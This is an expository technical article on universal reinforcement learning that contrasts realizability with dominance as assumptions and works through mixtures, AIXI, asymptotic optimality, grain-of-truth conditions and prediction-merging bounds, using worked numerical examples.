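# Realizability and dominance as assumptions for universal reinforcement-learning agents

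## Agents, environments and mixtures

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to collect reward by trial and error in an unknown environment. Most of its theory covers Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Much of it also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning, also called universal reinforcement learning, makes neither assumption. The environment's state may be hidden, what happens next may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago, and some actions may be impossible to undo.

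At this level of generality, it is impossible to prove that an agent will behave well without assuming some link between its initial beliefs and its true environment. Researchers have mostly relied on one of two assumptions. Realizability means that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Dominance means that the agent's prior beliefs assign every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. Often both assumptions hold, which makes them easy to confuse, but they lead to different proofs and suit different agents.

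### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors or send data packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor or a goal-checking module supplies the robot's reward. The theory usually assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

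A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The terms "agent" and "policy" are used almost interchangeably because the theory concerns only behaviour. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of percept e after history h and action a. It is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise. The letter μ stands for the true environment.

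Multiplying the one-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole history. If a deterministic policy π takes actions a₁, a₂, … and the percepts are e₁, e₂, …, then

ν(h | π) = ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) × …

The agent influences the environment only through its actions, and the environment influences the agent only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It describes a chess program accurately but is less accurate for a machine whose hardware is part of the world it acts on.

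### Value

An agent that lives forever could collect infinite reward under many policies, and a plain sum could not rank them. Discounting removes the problem. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected sum

V^π_ν(h) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ],

where r_t is the next reward. Because no reward exceeds 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 the ceiling is 10, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. For γ = 0.99999 the agent effectively looks about 100,000 steps ahead, a figure that Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, use to show how quickly exact planning becomes infeasible. Some authors multiply the sum by 1−γ so that values run from 0 to 1.

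The optimal value V*_ν(h) is the highest value that any policy can achieve in ν from history h onwards. If the agent knew μ, it would only have to find a policy that attains V*_μ. This planning problem is often very hard computationally, but it is clear what counts as a solution. For learning this is less clear, because the agent must choose actions before it knows which environment it is in.

### Classes, prior weights and updating

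The Bayesian approach starts from a class M of environments, finite or countably infinite, which serve as hypotheses. Each environment ν in M receives a positive prior weight w_ν, and the weights sum to 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the class:

ξ(h | π) = Σ w_ν ν(h | π).

The mixture ξ is itself an environment, since it gives a probability for every percept after every history. It averages the probabilities that the environments assign to whole histories, so its one-step predictions use weights updated on the history rather than the original weights. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the update as multiplying each weight w_ν by ν(e)/ξ(e) after percept e. An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than ξ did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

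In one example, the class contains two environments, ν₁ and ν₂, and the agent has two levers. Lever A gives reward 1 with probability 0.8 in ν₁ and 0.4 in ν₂, and otherwise gives 0. Lever B gives reward 1 with probability 0.5 in both. The environments have equal prior weights. The agent pulls lever A three times and receives 1, 1 and 0.

| Pull of lever A | Reward | Probability of that reward under ξ | New weight of ν₁ | New weight of ν₂ |
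|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.280 | 0.571 | 0.429 |

The product of the three mixture probabilities is 0.112, which is also the average of the two environments' probabilities for the whole sequence, 0.128 in ν₁ and 0.096 in ν₂. The mixture assigns every sequence at least half the probability that ν₁ assigns it, because ν₁ contributes half of its own probability to the average and ν₂'s contribution cannot be negative.

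The third pull lowers the weight of ν₁ without eliminating it. Leike points out that an unlikely percept only reduces belief in a stochastic environment, whereas one wrong percept falsifies a deterministic one. If the class had included an environment in which lever A always gives a positive reward, the single 0 would have permanently cut that environment's weight to zero.

### The Bayes-optimal agent and AIXI

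A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximises value in the mixture ξ. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the value of an experiment under ξ already includes the expected benefit of better decisions later.

Good value under ξ does not ensure good value under μ, as the lever example shows. Let ν₁ be the true environment and let γ be 0.9. A run of zeros from lever A makes ν₂ look likely, and in ν₂ lever B is the better choice. After four zeros in a row, the weight of ν₁ is 1/82, too small for the possible gain from lever A to make up for the expected loss from another pull. The agent therefore moves to lever B after four zeros at the latest. Lever B gives a reward equally often in both environments, so the agent's predictions about it are perfectly accurate, but its rewards leave the weights unchanged and the agent never returns to lever A. From then on it gets a value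 of 5, although 8 is available. An opening run of four zeros has probability 0.0016 in ν₁.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for an extremely large class of environments, with a prior that favours simplicity. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, represents environments as computer programs and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Later accounts often write the weight as 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for environment ν. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal Turing machine (in effect, the programming language), so the prior is not unique. Sunehag and Hutter use the name AIXI for the Bayes-optimal agent of any countable class, but Leike and Aslanides and colleagues reserve it for this universal case.

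"Universal" describes the breadth of the class. One version contains all computable environments, meaning those whose percept probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. The wider version contains all lower semicomputable environments, for which a program need only produce rising lower bounds that converge to each probability, without indicating how close they are. The wider class is technically convenient because a program can list its members, though some of them are defective environments whose percept probabilities sum to less than 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defend the restriction to computable environments by appealing to the strong Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that the physical universe is itself computable, perhaps with access to random noise. The breadth of the class makes AIXI incomputable. AIXI is also outside its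 own class of hypotheses, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, so it cannot consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues also specify that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do much better in a particular environment.

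### Asymptotic optimality

A guarantee that holds in every environment of a class has to leave time for learning. Lattimore and Hutter therefore proposed two criteria that look at the long run. Write h_t for the history that policy π has generated in μ by time t. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in M if, for every μ in M,

V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over the first n steps tends to 0 as n → ∞. In stochastic environments the convergence must occur with probability 1.

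The weak criterion lets an agent keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare. For example, an agent might act optimally except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it tries an action known to be poor. It makes 10 such trials in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million, so the average gap tends to zero. But the gap itself returns to a fixed size just before each trial, so the agent fails the strong criterion. Lattimore and Hutter tolerate these mistakes because an agent that keeps exploring in this way can still notice that a formerly bad option has become good. The Bayes-optimal agent stuck on lever B meets neither criterion, because its gap stays at 3.

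### Heaven and hell

Both criteria compare the agent with the best performance still attainable from its own history. Hutter's heaven-and-hell example rules out the more natural demand that the agent do nearly as well as a policy designed for μ from the start.

Two environments, μ₀ and μ₁, each allow two actions, 0 and 1. In μ₀, taking action 0 first leads to heaven, where every reward is 1 whatever the agent does, and taking action 1 first leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In μ₁ the results are reversed. The agent can't tell the environments apart before its first action, so whichever action it takes first, it gets no reward in one of them. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected reward is half the maximum in each environment, and any other odds give it less than half in one of them.

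More thorough learning would not help, because a Bayesian agent with weight ½ on each environment already identifies the true one from its first reward and predicts every later percept correctly. By then, however, it may be in hell. Realizability and dominance both hold here, since the true environment is in the class and has half the prior weight, but neither assumption keeps the agent out of traps.

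Hutter responded by counting errors differently. The agent had no information when it chose, so its choice should count as one wrong decision, not as the loss of every later reward. Measuring value from the agent's own history achieves this. In hell every policy earns 0, so the optimal value is also 0 and there is no gap between it and the agent's value.

By the same standard, an agent that deliberately enters a trap still counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and regard it as apparently unavoidable when learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an agent that destroys itself and is optimal from then on. They therefore ask that agents also satisfy axioms of rational choice, but concede that no such requirement can prevent disaster. They also consider an agent that first discards every action that would be disastrous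 under some hypothesis, but in the heaven and hell example this discards both actions. The guarantees are most informative for environments where the optimal value is the same after every history that can occur, because no mistake there does lasting damage.

Even a guarantee relative to the agent's own history requires some assumption about μ. For any deterministic policy, one can construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter use this construction against computable policies. The environment has no trap, since a different policy could receive the maximum reward from every history the original policy reaches, but the original policy never receives any reward.

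Sunehag and Hutter study what one must assume about μ to prove guarantees for optimistic agents. Such an agent follows the best policy for whichever environment in its current set offers the highest value. They prove results first under dominance and then under realizability.

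## How to state the two assumptions and tell them apart

Realizability is the easier of the two assumptions to write down. For a class M and a true environment μ, it is the condition

μ ∈ M.

Dominance compares μ with a single prior environment ξ. It holds if there is a constant c > 0 such that

ξ(h | π) ≥ c μ(h | π) for every finite history h and every policy π.

The constant c is chosen before the history, so the same value has to work for histories of ten steps and of ten million. The inequality also has to hold for whole histories, and a similar bound on one-step predictions would not be enough. If ξ gave each percept at least 0.9 times its true probability at every step, it could still give a history of 100 steps only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1/38,000, of its true probability. Finally, the inequality has to hold whatever the agent does. A policy affects the probability of a history only through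 the actions in it, so it is enough to check each possible sequence of actions and percepts once.

The constant cannot exceed 1, because the probabilities of all histories of a given length add up to 1 under both environments. It equals 1 only if ξ and μ give every history the same probability.

### Three claims that sound alike

It is easy to run together the following claims:

- μ is in M.
- The mixture ξ over M dominates μ.
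- Every prior environment in a finite set Ξ dominates μ.

If μ is in M, the mixture dominates μ with a constant c equal to the prior weight of μ, because ξ(h | π) ≥ w_μ μ(h | π). In the lever example, the equal mixture gives every sequence at least half its probability under ν₁, so c = ½. The constant can be extremely small and still satisfy the definition. Under the simplicity prior, an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits gets c = 2^(−1000).

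The argument works only if w_μ is positive, and only a countable class can give all its members positive weights. With a prior density over a continuous class, every single member has prior probability zero, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out. Suppose M contains a coin for every probability of heads from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior over that probability. The mixture gives a run of n heads the probability 1/(n+1). The coin that always lands heads is in M and gives the same run probability 1, so the ratio of the mixture's probability to the coin's falls below any positive constant as n grows. The *Treatise* recovers a weaker form of dominance by comparing ξ with the environments in a small neighbourhood of μ, but the resulting error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

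No prior environment ξ dominates every environment. Suppose there are two possible percepts, and a deterministic environment always returns the one that is less probable under ξ. After n steps, the history has probability 1 in this environment and at most 2^(−n) under ξ. Leike credits a version of this construction, for sequence prediction, to Shane Legg.

For optimistic agents with several priors, Sunehag and Hutter require dominance by every prior in a finite set Ξ. Each prior ξ in Ξ may have its own constant, but because Ξ is finite, the smallest constant works for all the priors. They write M for a set of hypotheses, but the optimistic agent uses the same formula to choose an action in both cases. One can therefore treat the same set as priors or as hypotheses and check which of the two conditions it meets.

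In the lever example, suppose the set is {ν₁, ν₂} and the true environment is ν₁. The set contains the true environment, but ν₂ does not dominate it. A run of n rewards from lever A has probability 0.8ⁿ in ν₁ and 0.4ⁿ in ν₂, so the ratio of the second to the first is 2^(−n), which falls below any positive constant as n grows. If lever A always paid in ν₁ and never in ν₂, the ratio would be zero after one pull. The equal mixture of ν₁ and ν₂ still dominates ν₁ with c = ½.

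For the converse, let Ξ contain two mixtures of these environments, one with weights ½ and ½ and the other with weights 0.9 and 0.1. They dominate ν₁ with constants ½ and 0.9, but ν₁ is not in Ξ.

If every prior in Ξ dominates μ, so does any mixture over Ξ. One dominating prior with positive weight is enough for the mixture to dominate μ, so requiring every prior to do so is a stronger condition. That condition is easiest to meet when each prior is a mixture over a broad class. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a designer who cannot single out one universal Turing machine for AIXI could choose several. Each machine gives a different universal mixture, and each mixture dominates every computable environment.

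### Dominance without membership

Suppose the true environment tosses a fair coin once, before the agent's first action, and then behaves as ν₁ if the coin landed heads and as ν₂ if it landed tails. This environment gives every history the same probability as the equal mixture ξ, so ξ dominates it with c = 1. But it is not in M = {ν₁, ν₂}, because it gives the rewards 1, 1 and 0 from lever A a different probability than either member does.

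If the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time, the true environment is ¼ν₁ + ¾ν₂. Two thirds of this is ⅙ν₁ + ½ν₂, which never exceeds ξ = ½ν₁ + ½ν₂, so ξ dominates the true environment with c = ⅔.

The "true environment" can mean the whole process, including the toss, or only the component that the toss selects. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, read a mixture as a two-stage process in which nature first draws a component, and that component then generates the data. One could therefore argue that realizability holds, because after the toss the environment is either ν₁ or ν₂. Whether it does can't be decided from the probabilities, which are the same under both descriptions.

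*The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Nyarko, 1998) examines a similar ambiguity in game theory. Two equivalent descriptions of a game can differ in whether a player's "type" already includes the outcome of a randomization. Nyarko proposes that results should not depend on the choice of description. Some results about beliefs converging to an equilibrium meet this standard, but results about Bayesian learning and the convergence of actual play violate it.

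Dominance can also hold for environments that, unlike the earlier coin-toss environments, are not mixtures of members of M. Suppose M contains only fair coin tosses, so that ξ is also fair coin tosses, and let μ be the same except that the first toss always lands heads. A sequence that starts with heads is twice as probable under μ as under ξ, and any other sequence has probability 0 under μ, so ξ dominates μ with c = ½.

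More generally, conditioning ξ on an event of probability p multiplies the probability of any sequence by at most 1/p, so ξ dominates the conditioned distribution with c = p. If the first 20 tosses of a fair coin must land heads, c is about one in a million. If every toss must land heads, p is zero and dominance fails.

Even when the class contains all computable environments, its mixture dominates some environments outside the class. One example is an environment that tosses a coin once to choose between two different computable environments, where the probability of heads is an incomputable number. Some of its history probabilities are then incomputable, so it is outside the class. But the universal mixture gives positive weight to both computable environments, so it dominates the coin-tossing one with c at least the smaller of the two weights.

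### Rewriting the mixture to include the truth

Whenever ξ dominates μ, it is possible to rewrite ξ as a mixture that includes μ. Suppose that the constant is c < 1, and define

ρ(h | π) = (ξ(h | π) − c μ(h | π)) / (1 − c).

Then ρ is itself an environment:

- Dominance ensures that none of these values is negative.
- The empty history has probability 1 under both ξ and μ, so under ρ it has probability (1 − c)/(1 − c) = 1.
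- After any history and next action, the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to the probability of the history. This is true of ξ and of μ, so it is also true of ρ.
- Later actions do not affect the probabilities of earlier percepts under ξ or μ, so they do not affect them under ρ either.

Leike notes that one can define an environment through its history probabilities in this way, and that dividing the probability of a continuation by the probability of the history so far recovers the one-step probabilities. (After a history with probability 0 under ρ, any one-step probabilities will do.) Rearranging the definition gives

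ξ = c μ + (1 − c) ρ,

so ξ is a mixture of μ and ρ in which μ has weight c. If c = 1, then ξ is already μ.

The subtraction requires dominance to hold for every sequence of actions. If the inequality held under only one policy, ρ could be negative on histories that other policies produce. When ξ is a universal mixture whose percept probabilities sum to less than 1, those of ρ may also sum to less than 1, but the rewriting still works as long as those of μ sum to 1.

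When the true environment is fair tosses conditioned on the first landing heads, ρ is fair tosses conditioned on the first landing tails. When the true environment is ¼ν₁ + ¾ν₂, c = ⅔ and ρ is ν₁, so the equal mixture of ν₁ and ν₂ is also a mixture of the true environment and ν₁, with weights ⅔ and ⅓.

The original hypotheses can stay on the list. Since ξ = ½ξ + ½ξ, we can write the first copy of ξ as a mixture over M and the second as a mixture of μ and ρ. The combined list then contains all of M as well as μ, and μ has weight at least c/2.

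So ξ dominates μ exactly when ξ can be written as a mixture that gives μ positive weight. For a given μ, dominance depends only on ξ, while realizability depends on which hypotheses the agent lists. Jackson and colleagues observe that any probability distribution over a process has infinitely many Bayesian representations. For example, one can represent fair coin tosses as a single fair coin, as an equal mixture of the two conditioned processes above, or as a uniform distribution over all infinite sequences of heads and tails. Jackson and colleagues look for a natural representation, whose components can be learned from observations and are sufficient for prediction. The uniform distribution over sequences does not qualify, because no number of tosses reveals how the sequence continues.

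Whether the choice of list matters depends on the agent. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises value in ξ, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the list used to write ξ. A theorem about this agent that requires only that μ have positive weight therefore applies to every μ that ξ dominates.

An optimistic agent can behave differently when its list of hypotheses changes. Given ν₁ and ν₂ separately, and no rule for discarding hypotheses, it pulls lever A forever, because the value is 8 under ν₁ and only 5 under ν₂. Given only their equal mixture, it is Bayes-optimal and stops pulling lever A if the first four pulls all return 0.

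### Weaker conditions than dominance

Leike's 2016 thesis places dominance at the top of a ladder of conditions that relate beliefs to the truth. Leike states them for probability distributions over sequences, and an environment together with a fixed policy gives such a distribution. The conditions are easiest to compare through the ratio

R_t = ξ(h_t | π) / μ(h_t | π),

where h_t is the history that π has generated in μ by time t. The ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value is never above its current one. A non-negative quantity with this property, known as a supermartingale, converges with probability 1. The conditions differ in how small they allow the ratio to become.

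| Condition | Definition | What it requires of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | ξ gives every history at least c times its true probability | Never below c, on any history |
| Absolute continuity | Every event with probability 0 under ξ has probability 0 under μ | Does not tend to 0, with μ-probability 1 |
| Weak dominance | (1/t) log R_t → 0 with μ-probability 1 | May tend to 0, but not exponentially fast |
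| Local absolute continuity | Every finite history with probability 0 under ξ has probability 0 under μ | Never reaches 0, with μ-probability 1 |

Each condition implies the one below it. A ratio that never falls below c cannot tend to 0. If the ratio converges to a positive number, its logarithm also converges, so the logarithm divided by t tends to 0. If the ratio ever reaches 0, it stays there and weak dominance fails.

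Absolute continuity is enough for the agent's predictions to merge with the truth, and Sunehag and Hutter assume dominance because it implies absolute continuity. Local absolute continuity is a much weaker condition. It ensures that any history the agent may observe had positive prior probability, so that Bayes' rule can update the weights.

Leike gives an example of absolute continuity without dominance. A source μ produces 1 with probability ⅔ and 0 with probability ⅓ until the first 0 appears, then behaves like a fair coin. The prior ξ is a fair coin throughout. An initial run of t ones has probability (1/2)^t under ξ and (2/3)^t under μ, so the ratio of ξ to μ is (3/4)^t, or about 0.056 after 10 ones and 0.003 after 20. This ratio eventually falls below any positive c, so ξ does not dominate μ.

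The ratio tends to 0 only on the infinite sequence of ones, which has probability 0 under μ because the probability of t ones, (2/3)^t, tends to 0. On every other sequence, the first 0 comes after some number n of ones. The ratio then becomes (3/2)(3/4)^n and stays there, because ξ and μ agree about every later toss. With probability 1 the ratio therefore has a positive limit, so absolute continuity holds.

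In this example, ξ cannot be rewritten as a mixture that includes μ, because with c = 0.01 the difference ξ − cμ becomes negative after 17 ones, and a smaller positive c only delays this. But the source can also be described as first drawing the number n of ones before the first 0. Once n is fixed, the source is fair coin tossing conditioned on n ones followed by a 0, which ξ dominates with c = 2^(−(n+1)). This constant shrinks toward 0 as n grows, and no single positive constant works for every n.

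The mixture over all coins with a uniform prior on their bias shows that weak dominance does not imply absolute continuity. It gives a sequence with k heads in t tosses the probability 1/((t+1)N), where N is the number of sequences with that many heads. Any particular coin gives these N sequences equal probabilities, so each has probability at most 1/N. The mixture's probability is therefore at least 1/(t+1) times the coin's, and this factor falls too slowly to violate weak dominance. But absolute continuity fails if the true coin is fair, because the long-run fraction of heads is then ½ with probability 1, while the mixture gives that event probability 0.

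Leike calls a bound of this kind dominance with coefficients. It replaces the constant c with 1/f(t), where f is a function of the history's length t, and it implies weak dominance if f grows more slowly than any exponential. For example, Schmidhuber's speed prior, a variant of the simplicity prior that penalises slow programs, dominates every deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time, with an f that grows polynomially.

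Local absolute continuity is compatible with badly wrong beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability ⅓, but ξ assigns heads probability ⅔. Every finite sequence has positive probability under both, so local absolute continuity holds. Each head doubles the ratio of ξ's probability to the true probability, and each tail halves it. About two thirds of the tosses land tails, so the ratio shrinks roughly like 2^(−t/3), which violates weak dominance. Leike uses the same pair of coins to show that absolute continuity can fail too. Under the true coin, the long-run fraction of heads is at most ½ with probability 1, but under ξ this event has probability 0.

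### The phrase "grain of truth"

The phrase comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with private beliefs about the other players' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. In reinforcement-learning terms, a player's environment is the game together with the other players' strategies.

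In an earlier discussion paper on the two-player case, Kalai and Lehrer explain that beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player assigns positive probability to the strategy the opponent chose. The players then eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other. Nyarko criticises this result, among others, for depending on how one describes randomization.

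*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) works through one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each time t, there is a strategy that cooperates until t and defects from then on, and another strategy never defects first. All of these strategies respond to any defection by defecting forever. The list of strategies is countable, so a player can give each one a positive weight. If the opponent's strategy has weight 0.001, the player's beliefs dominate the true environment with c = 0.001. A best response to such beliefs is also on the list, so both players can hold beliefs of this kind about each other. Finding larger classes of strategies with this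 property is known as the grain of truth problem.

As Kalai and Lehrer explain it, "grain of truth" amounts to realizability with a positive weight. Leike uses the phrase as another name for dominance, citing Kalai and Lehrer and a 1996 paper by Lehrer and Smorodinsky. The difference is small, since a player whose beliefs dominate the truth can rewrite them as beliefs that give the truth a positive weight.

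Wyeth and colleagues use "grain of truth" for a weaker condition. Their "grain of truth property" requires only that the true environment be absolutely continuous with respect to the player's mixture, while their "strong grain of truth property" requires the true environment to be in the class with a positive weight w. Both properties also require the class of strategies to contain a best response to the player's beliefs.

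Wyeth and colleagues point out that under the strong property, the density of μ relative to ξ (the limit of μ/ξ along a history) is at most 1/w. This is dominance with c = w in different notation. In Leike's example with 0s and 1s, the density is (2/3)(4/3)^n when the first 0 comes after n ones. It is finite with probability 1 but unbounded.

Wyeth and colleagues use the two properties to prove different theorems. When the players know which repeated game they are playing, only the weaker property is needed to show that Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. When the game is unknown, the paper uses a version of the strong property for players that use Thompson sampling. These players draw a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and act optimally for it.

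## What dominance guarantees about prediction

If ξ dominates μ, the agent's prediction errors add up to a finite total over its life, and its forecast of its own future converges to the truth. Both results hold for a fixed policy π. Under that policy, μ and ξ each define a probability distribution over histories, and comparing the two distributions is an ordinary prediction problem. A fixed policy can still react to what the agent observes. A Bayes-optimal agent follows a single policy throughout its life, even though its beliefs change.

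### A finite total error

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction is from the truth. For the next percept after history h and action a, it is

KL(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) ln [ μ(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a) ],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if ξ rules out a percept that can occur.

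In the lever example, suppose ν₁ is the true environment. The equal mixture assigns probability 0.6 to a reward from the first pull of lever A, while the true probability is 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092 nats.

The probability of a history is a product of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of μ(h | π)/ξ(h | π) is a sum of one-step logarithms. Averaging over the histories that π generates in μ turns each term into the expected divergence at that step. The total over the first n steps is therefore

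E[ ln ( μ(h_n | π) / ξ(h_n | π) ) ] ≤ ln(1/c).

The inequality holds because dominance implies that the ratio is at most 1/c on every history. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so it also bounds the total over an infinite lifetime.

If a class has 1,024 equally weighted members, including μ, then c = 2^(−10) and the limit is 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 nats. Halving c adds only 0.69 nats, so even the tiny constants of the simplicity prior give usable bounds. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693 nats.

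In the lever example, c is ½ and the limit is 0.693 nats. If the agent always pulls lever A, the first pull contributes an expected 0.092 nats and the second adds 0.074. The total approaches 0.693 as the weight of ν₁ approaches 1.

### What the bound means for individual predictions

The divergence is at least as large as the squared error, which is the sum over percepts of the squared difference between true and predicted probability. The total expected squared error is therefore also at most ln(1/c). *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* explains how to convert such a total into a number of bad predictions. For example, if there are two possible percepts and c = 2^(−10), then ln(1/c) is about 6.93. A prediction that is off by at least 0.1 has a squared error of at least 0.02, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 6.93/0.02, or about 347.

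The bound does not determine when the bad predictions occur. Suppose the class contains two equally weighted environments. Both return percept 1 for the first million steps, and then one switches permanently to 0. If the true environment is the one that switches, the agent predicts perfectly for a million steps and then gives the next percept probability ½. The divergence at that step is ln 2, equal to the whole bound, and every later prediction is perfect.

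Leike also derives bounds on the number of wrong guesses made by a predictor that always names the percept most probable under ξ. If μ is deterministic, each wrong guess means the true percept had probability at most ½ under ξ, so the ratio of ξ to μ at least halves. The ratio starts at 1 and cannot fall below c, so c = 2^(−10) allows at most ten wrong guesses.

In a stochastic environment, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. If its expected number of mistakes is E, a predictor that uses ξ makes at most

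2 ln(1/c) + 2 √(2E ln(1/c))

more in expectation. With c = 2^(−10) and E = 10,000, this is about 760 extra mistakes. Leike proves a much better bound for environments with two percepts whose probabilities stay at least ε away from ½. In that case, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most ln(1/c)/ε. If the probabilities are always 0.8 and 0.2, ε is 0.3 and the limit is about 23, however long the predictor runs.

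These guarantees are for the exact mixture ξ, which a real system might only approximate. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor ρ whose total divergence from ξ is at most η bits, averaged over sequences drawn from ξ. They show that ρ's total divergence from a true environment with weight w is at most about 1.6 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits. With η = 0.01, reducing w from 2^(−10) to 2^(−20) raises the first term in the brackets from 10 to 20 and the second from about 10.2 to about 10,500.

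The second term, η/w, is large because an approximation can give useless predictions for a long time after a history that is very improbable under ξ. Such a history contributes little to the average error, but if μ always produces it, the agent meets all of those bad predictions. Li and Teng prove that the η/w term is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The extra squared error is only proportional to η when averaged over environments according to their prior weights.

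### What realizability adds

None of the bounds for the exact mixture requires μ to be in M. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the limit ln(1/w_μ) for a true environment in the class, but uses membership only in the last step, to show that μ/ξ never exceeds 1/w_μ. Realizability therefore supplies a value for c, and the rest of the proof depends only on ξ. The same is true of the results about merging and value.

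An environment outside the class can have a better bound than one inside it. For the environment that tosses a fair coin once to choose between ν₁ and ν₂, c is 1 and the bound is ln 1 = 0, so the agent's predictions are exact from the start. If the true environment is ν₁, which is in the class, the bound is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

### Merging of predictions about the whole future

An agent that plans ahead needs accurate forecasts of more than the next percept. The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is

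d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|,

the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between the probabilities they give to any event A. Here P and Q are the distributions of the entire future under μ and ξ, given the history so far and the policy π. An event can concern infinitely many percepts, such as "lever A will pay at least once more". The predictions merge if this distance tends to 0 with μ-probability 1 along the history that π generates.

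The finite bound that dominance gives is almost enough by itself to prove merging. Because the total expected divergence is finite, the part after time t tends to 0 as t grows. This remainder equals the expected KL divergence between the two distributions of the whole future. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the expected distance also tends to 0.

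In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the stronger result that the predictions merge with μ-probability 1 if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ under π. Dominance implies absolute continuity, so it guarantees merging. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni explain in *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) that the theorem can describe either two people with different beliefs who come to agree or one person whose beliefs come to match the process that generates the data.

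Absolute continuity guarantees merging even when the total expected divergence is infinite. For example, let ξ be a fair coin, and let μ be a source whose first tail comes at toss n with probability proportional to 1/n², after which the tosses are fair. Under ξ, the first tail comes at toss n with probability 2^(−n), so the logarithm of the ratio μ/ξ grows roughly in proportion to n. Because the expected value of n is infinite under μ, the total expected divergence is infinite too. But a tail eventually appears with probability 1 under μ, and the two forecasts are identical from then on.

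The theorem sets no limit on how long merging can take. In Leike's example of a source that favours 1 until the first 0, the distance from the fair-coin forecast stays at 7/36, or about 0.19, after any number of ones and drops to zero as soon as a 0 appears.

Absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. Pomatto and colleagues show that if ξ gives every finite history positive probability and its predictions merge with μ, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ.

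QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a simulated coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. Two observers have different prior densities over the coin's bias, so one initially expects heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89. After 600 tosses, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, and both observers' predictions for the next toss converge to 0.65. But neither observer's forecast of the whole future merges with the truth. Like the uniform mixture over coins, both observers always give probability 0 to the true long-run fraction of heads, so their distance from the truth remains 1.

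### Proof sketch for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The proof follows the likelihood ratio

L_t = μ(h_t | π) / ξ(h_t | π),

which is the reciprocal of the earlier ratio R_t. If ξ generates the history, L_t is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the history so far, equals its current value. To see why, note that percept e has probability ξ(e | h, a) and multiplies the ratio by μ(e | h, a)/ξ(e | h, a). Averaging this factor over percepts gives the sum of the true probabilities, which is 1. On the first pull of lever A, for example, the ratio moves from 1 to 4/3 with probability 0.6 and to ½ with probability 0.4, an average of 1.

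A non-negative martingale converges with probability 1, so L_t tends to a finite limit L with ξ-probability 1. Because μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, the convergence also holds with μ-probability 1, and L is the density of μ with respect to ξ. The μ-probability of any event is therefore the integral of L over that event under ξ. This integral is 0 for the event L = 0, so L is positive with μ-probability 1.

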